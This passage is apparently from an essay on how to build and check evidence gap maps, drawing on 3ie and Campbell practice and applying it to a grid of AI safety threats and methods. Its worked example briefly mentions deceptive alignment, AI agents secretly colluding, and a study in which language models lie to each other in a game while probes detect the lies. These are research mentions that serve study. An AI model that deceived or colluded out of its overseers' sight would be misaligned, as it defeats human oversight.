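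The post had expected plenty of easy progress on power-averseness because so few people had tried it, but its list of criticisms included a reason for doubt: "What entity wants to limit its power?" Delaney and colleagues raised a similar problem two years later, noting that a model that avoids gaining power may also be worse at the long, complicated tasks that companies want to sell. A shortage of customers is harder to fix than a shortage of researchers, and anyone who asked in 2022 why the area was empty could have found this problem.

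## How should a map-maker check and report an empty cell?

Researchers in health, education and international development have been making maps like these since 2003, and some have written rules for making them. Their usual format is the evidence gap map, a table with programmes along one side (police patrols, bus subsidies, crop insurance) and outcomes along the other (crime, income, health). Each cell holds the studies that measured that programme's effect on that outcome. Saran and White (2018), in *Evidence and gap maps*, point out that people who commission these maps often misunderstand them. A map usually shows how much evidence exists, not whether the programme worked.

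The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie) and the Campbell Collaboration set most of the rules for gap maps. 3ie funds and collects studies of development programmes, and made its first gap map in 2010. Campbell publishes reviews of research on social policy.

### How to make an evidence gap map

White (2021), in *The strategic use of evidence and gap maps to build evidence architecture*, lists five steps. The team first states the scope, including which people, programmes, outcomes and types of study count, and then searches systematically. Two people screen every record against the written criteria, and two people code every study they keep. The team then analyses and reports the results.

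Double screening matters a great deal for empty cells. If each screener misses 10 percent of the relevant papers, two working independently will both miss only 1 percent. But two people with the same vague definition will tend to miss the same papers. White, Albers and colleagues (2020), in *Guidance for producing a Campbell evidence and gap map*, therefore ask for a dictionary that defines every label, preferably with an example study for each, and a trial run of the coding on 20 to 30 studies.

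They also want "a few large holes" rather than many small ones. In their ideal map, each axis has four to six broad headings, divided into a total of 20 to 25 subcategories. That makes 16 to 36 broad cells and 400 to 625 fine ones, and few AI safety corpora could fill that many fine cells. They warn that the people a team consults will push for more categories, because everyone wants their own programme named.

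Map-makers do not always follow the rules. Snilstveit, Vojtkova and colleagues (2013) admit in *Evidence Gap Maps* that 3ie's early maps did not always have a second screener. Khalil, Welch and colleagues (2025) report in *Methodology for mapping reviews, evidence maps, and gap maps* that more than 70 percent of the mapping reviews they had examined lacked a protocol, a plan written in advance. Without a protocol, readers cannot tell whether the team changed its categories after seeing which cells were empty.

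### Missing studies and missing reviews

*3ie evidence gap maps* (Snilstveit, Bhatia and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two kinds of gap. An absolute gap is a cell with few or no impact evaluations, which are studies that estimate what a programme changed. A synthesis gap is a cell with plenty of evaluations but no recent, good review of them. Filling an absolute gap requires new experiments or trials, while filling a synthesis gap requires a review of the existing ones.

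Some maps include only reviews, so a blank cell on them does not mean that nobody has done a study. A filled cell on such a map can also hide a lack of studies. 3ie's 2011 map of HIV and AIDS programmes included two reviews on care for affected families and children, but neither had found any studies that met its criteria. Those cells were better evidence of an absence than any blank on the map, because the reviewers had searched for exactly that work and found none.

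AI safety maps rarely distinguish position papers from experiments. If a cell contains three position papers that call for research on a problem, but no experiments, someone who counts papers would call it covered.

### Cells that nobody needs to fill

Neither 3ie nor Campbell has a rule for cells that should stay empty. 3ie's *How to use evidence gap maps* (2024), a short guide for readers, says that cells with few or no impact evaluations show where future evaluations "should be focused", and names no exceptions.

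Map-makers consider relevance when they choose the axes. Under the 2013 method, rows should cover the important programmes in a sector, and columns should cover the outcomes policymakers care about. But a sensible row and column can still meet in a pointless cell. White and colleagues print part of a homelessness map with a row for end-of-life care and a column for public attitudes. Both belong on the map, but it is hard to see who would need a trial of whether hospice care for homeless people changes public opinion.

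The Campbell guidance leaves that judgment to a later consultation about research priorities, based on the map and on what funders want to know. Two maps use evidence of need from outside the grid. *Using science technology innovation and partnerships* compares the supply of studies with the demand for new evidence, which its makers assessed partly by consulting experts. *Mapping the evidence and gaps of interventions for pediatric chronic pain* compares its gaps with research priorities that patients and clinicians helped to set.

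Most map-makers skip this step, or at least don't describe it. Fredlund, Rogers and colleagues (2024), in *What are the methodological characteristics of evidence and gap maps?*, examined 145 published maps. Of these, 125 mention gaps in the discussion section, 49 mention them in the methods section, and only eight give any detail on how the team identified them. By that standard, it was normal for Saha and colleagues to write only a few sentences about their empty rows. Fredlund and colleagues conclude that every team should carry out a separate "gap analysis" after finishing the map, and should involve people with a stake in the subject.

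### Do funders act on the maps?

Some funders use evidence maps to plan or review their funding. After a 3ie map showed little evidence on how to get farmers to buy crop insurance, 3ie used British aid money to fund 14 studies on the question. White describes a research programme on farming and nutrition that required applicants to justify their proposals using a map. Porticus, a foundation, compared its child protection grants with a map and found that one group of grants, mainly for safeguarding work, was in areas with little evidence.

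Funders consider more than how empty a cell is. When a British-funded research centre mapped the existing gap maps in international development, it found none on transport and only one each on energy and economic policy. It chose to make new maps on transport, access to justice and disability after talking to the government's development department, which was about to host an international summit on disability.

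That case also shows why it is difficult to measure what a map achieves. A department with a summit coming up might well have paid for disability research without the map. White was chief executive of the Campbell Collaboration when he wrote up these cases, and he chose them to illustrate the approach. None of the cases compares funders who had a map with similar funders who did not. Fredlund and colleagues found little research on how useful maps are for making decisions. So there is decent evidence that maps influence what funders pay for, but very little on whether funders spend the money better as a result.

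### Five checks

A map-maker in AI safety can borrow the screening and coding rules almost unchanged, but has to add the gap analysis. The five checks below follow the five premises behind a research gap, roughly from cheapest to most expensive:

1. **Is the combination possible?** Describe, in one sentence, a study that would fill the cell. This takes minutes.
2. **Does work in another cell already cover it?** Name that work and put it through the transfer test. This takes an hour or more, depending on how well the map-maker knows the neighbouring fields.
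3. **Would chance or fine categories leave the cell empty anyway?** Compare it with the number of papers expected from its row and column, and see whether the blank survives when similar categories merge.
4. **Does a targeted search still find nothing?** Allow a day or two for each cell.
5. **Do people who know the area think the work is worth doing?** Ask them before mentioning that the cell is empty. This can take weeks, most of them spent waiting for replies.

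The third check needs only a calculator once the counts are ready, so it can come earlier. If the other checks show that a combination is impossible or already covered, the map-maker can stop. If chance explains the blank, it makes sense to continue only if there is another reason to care about the cell, such as a high rating in an expert survey.

AI safety maps most need to improve on the fourth check, and 3ie's early advice isn't much help. In 2013, Snilstveit and colleagues wrote that a search could be less extensive if the map was meant to guide research funding, but needed to be comprehensive if it was meant to guide policy. This seems backwards for finding gaps, because missing one paper makes little difference to a cell with 30 but can make a cell with only one look empty. Snilstveit and colleagues do cite a test on brain and spinal injury research in which a simple search missed nothing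 important that a much broader one had found. That result may not apply to AI safety, which lacks the standard keywords that medicine has.

For a targeted search, the map-maker starts with the one-sentence description of the study and lists other words for each part of it. The search should cover places the original corpus left out, such as company websites and research forums. The Campbell guidance suggests following the references in about 20 of the most recent studies and looking up who has cited the 10 to 20 best-known ones. It also suggests looking for studies in progress, which in AI safety means checking grant announcements and asking researchers. If the search finds no matching study, the map-maker should check that it does find a few papers already known to be close to the topic before trusting the result.

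One person could screen 500 records for a single cell in less than a day. White and colleagues expect a full map to bring in 15,000 to 30,000 records, which take four to six weeks of full-time work to screen, or roughly 750 to 1,000 a day. Language models can also speed up the search, and this is a fairly safe use for them because anyone can open a paper the model finds and check whether it fills the cell. The map-maker still has to search if the model finds nothing.

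Searching also protects map-makers from underestimating the size of a field. When White and his colleagues mapped research on preventing youth violence, they expected 400 to 600 studies and found more than 2,000.

### A legend that replaces the blank

After these checks the map-maker knows why a cell is empty, and an empty square throws that information away. A better map has an entry in every cell:

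| Entry | Meaning | What the note should include |
|---|---|---|
| Work exists | At least one study belongs here | How many, of what kind, and whether they agree |
| Impossible | No study could belong here | The contradiction or obstacle |
| Covered | Work in another cell deals with the problem | The work, and what has to transfer |
| Open | Nobody has finished a targeted search | The expected count, and anything found so far |
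| None found | A targeted search found nothing | Where, in which words and languages, and by whom |
| Not needed | None found, and informed people see little value in the work | Who they were, and their reasons |
| Gap | None found, and informed people think the work is worth doing | Who they were, and their reasons |

The map-maker first marks every cell without a paper as "open". This is the most important difference from an ordinary grid, where an empty cell counts as a gap until somebody objects.

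The entry for existing work needs a note because a full cell can have problems too. *Individual factors associated with arterial and limb occlusion pressure*, a review in exercise medicine, distinguishes topics with inconsistent results, topics with few studies and topics with none. Researchers need to repeat the work on the first kind under standard conditions, whereas the other two need basic studies first. A gap can also lie between two full cells. 3ie found that evaluations of forestry and farming programmes typically measured effects on the environment or on people's welfare, but not both, so they could not show whether one came at the expense of the other.

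Each entry also needs a date. White and colleagues recommend updating a map every year. The Inter-American Development Bank's guide, *Evidence Gap Maps as a Tool for Evidence-Informed Decision-Making* (Acosta, Kang and Shisler, 2025), suggests every three to five years. Only 14 of the 145 maps that Fredlund and colleagues examined mentioned a plan for updates. In AI safety, a "none found" entry is probably worth rechecking after six months. An "impossible" entry needs rechecking only if the obstacle is empirical rather than formal.

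### A worked example

Here is a small grid of four threats and five methods. Suppose that a map-maker has found work for nine of the 20 cells and has started checking the other 11:

| Threat | Human feedback | Unlearning | Interpretability | Evaluations | Hardware security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | Work exists | Work exists | Work exists | Work exists | Covered |
| Deceptive alignment | Work exists | Open | Work exists | Work exists | Open |
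| Failures between interacting AI systems | Open | Open | Open | Work exists | Open |
| Theft of model weights | Impossible | Open | Open | Open | Work exists |

**Theft and human feedback.** A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and a thief steals them by copying files. Human feedback changes how the model answers questions, but the thief can copy the files without asking it anything. The one-sentence study for this cell would be "Researchers reward a model for answers that make its files harder to copy", but no answer could do that.

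The pair is worth rewording before the map-maker crosses it out. Raters could reward a model for refusing to help hackers break into a company's servers, but that study belongs under hacking. They could also train a model not to copy itself to another computer, which would make the cell possible if the map counts self-copying as theft. The note should therefore read something like "Impossible, December 2026. Theft here means copying by people."

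Combining **biological misuse and hardware security** is possible, since secure hardware could keep a terrorist from stealing a model and removing its safeguards. But the relevant research is in the theft row. For example, *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways to attack a company's model weights. It recommends defences including confidential computing, in which the hardware protects the weights even while the model is running.

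That work covers this cell only if the terrorist has to steal the weights, which is true only if the developer keeps them private. A terrorist could also use the company's own chatbot without having the weights, but the defences against that, such as refusals and filters, belong in other columns. The entry is "covered", with a note that it applies to theft of private models and depends on how well the security works. A trial in which hired experts try to steal the weights would be good evidence of this security's strength.

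The empty cell where interacting systems meet interpretability looks like a promising gap. The combination makes sense, because a researcher could look inside several AI agents for signs that they are secretly working together. Work on single models doesn't obviously cover this, since a group can fail even if each member seems harmless.

Chance is a reasonable explanation for an empty cell if the corpus is small. Suppose it has 60 papers, of which five are about interacting systems and 12 are about interpretability. By chance alone, we would expect one paper on both topics, and that cell would be empty about a third of the time.

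For a cell like multi-agent interpretability, the search matters most, because AI agents have improved so quickly that a map from early 2025 is of little use. The search terms should include "collusion", "hidden messages", "deception" and "probes" (simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity), because few researchers would call their work "multi-agent interpretability". One result is *Among Us* (2025), in which Satvik Golechha and Adrià Garriga-Alonso had language models play a party game that requires some players to lie to the rest. Probes trained on other data were good at detecting the lies.

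A map-maker could easily have filed that paper under deception. It arguably belongs in this cell too, because the agents deceived one another, although they were following the rules of a game and not conspiring against their supervisors. The cell is probably not empty, but its entry should stay "open", with a note about this paper, until someone has searched the rest of 2025 and all of 2026.

**Theft and unlearning.** The work on removing a model's knowledge of virology, already listed in the row for biological misuse, does not cover this cell. Removing that knowledge would make a stolen model less dangerous only if the knowledge stayed lost when the thief trained the model further. Researchers have repeatedly recovered "unlearned" knowledge with a modest amount of extra training, so the claim of coverage fails the transfer test. A study of unlearning that survives such training would fill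 the cell. Some researchers are working on this, so the next step is to search for such a study.

Someone reading the original grid quickly would have counted 11 gaps. Four of them have now had at least a first check, and none can yet be called a gap.

### When a quick grid is enough

Full checking is slow. White and colleagues expect one or two senior researchers and two juniors to take six to 12 months to produce a map, while 3ie allows three to six months. Part of an AI safety map would be out of date by the time it was finished.

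3ie also describes a faster option, an "evidence inventory", which is a categorised list of studies from up to four databases and takes five to 10 days. A map-maker can also save time by combining several recent maps instead of running a new search, as 3ie did for Britain's foreign ministry in a map on farming and food security. 3ie's *Evidence gap maps*, the page that lists its maps, labels this one a "Rapid Evidence Map" and explains how the team made it, so readers can judge how far to trust its empty cells.

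A quick grid meant to generate ideas can be even rougher than that. Someone who spends an afternoon crossing threats with methods may think of a study nobody has considered, and doesn't need two screeners for that. But the same grid is too rough to use as proof of neglect in a survey or grant application.

Running all five checks on every blank would waste time. The first check can clear many cells in an afternoon. The slower ones can wait until somebody intends to act on a particular cell, such as a funder with a million dollars to spend or a student choosing a thesis. A few days of searching is little time compared with either commitment. Snilstveit and colleagues set a minimum that suits any grid, which is a note on the sources, methods and period of the search. For a grid made in an afternoon, one line would be enough: "We have not searched for work that belongs in the blank cells."
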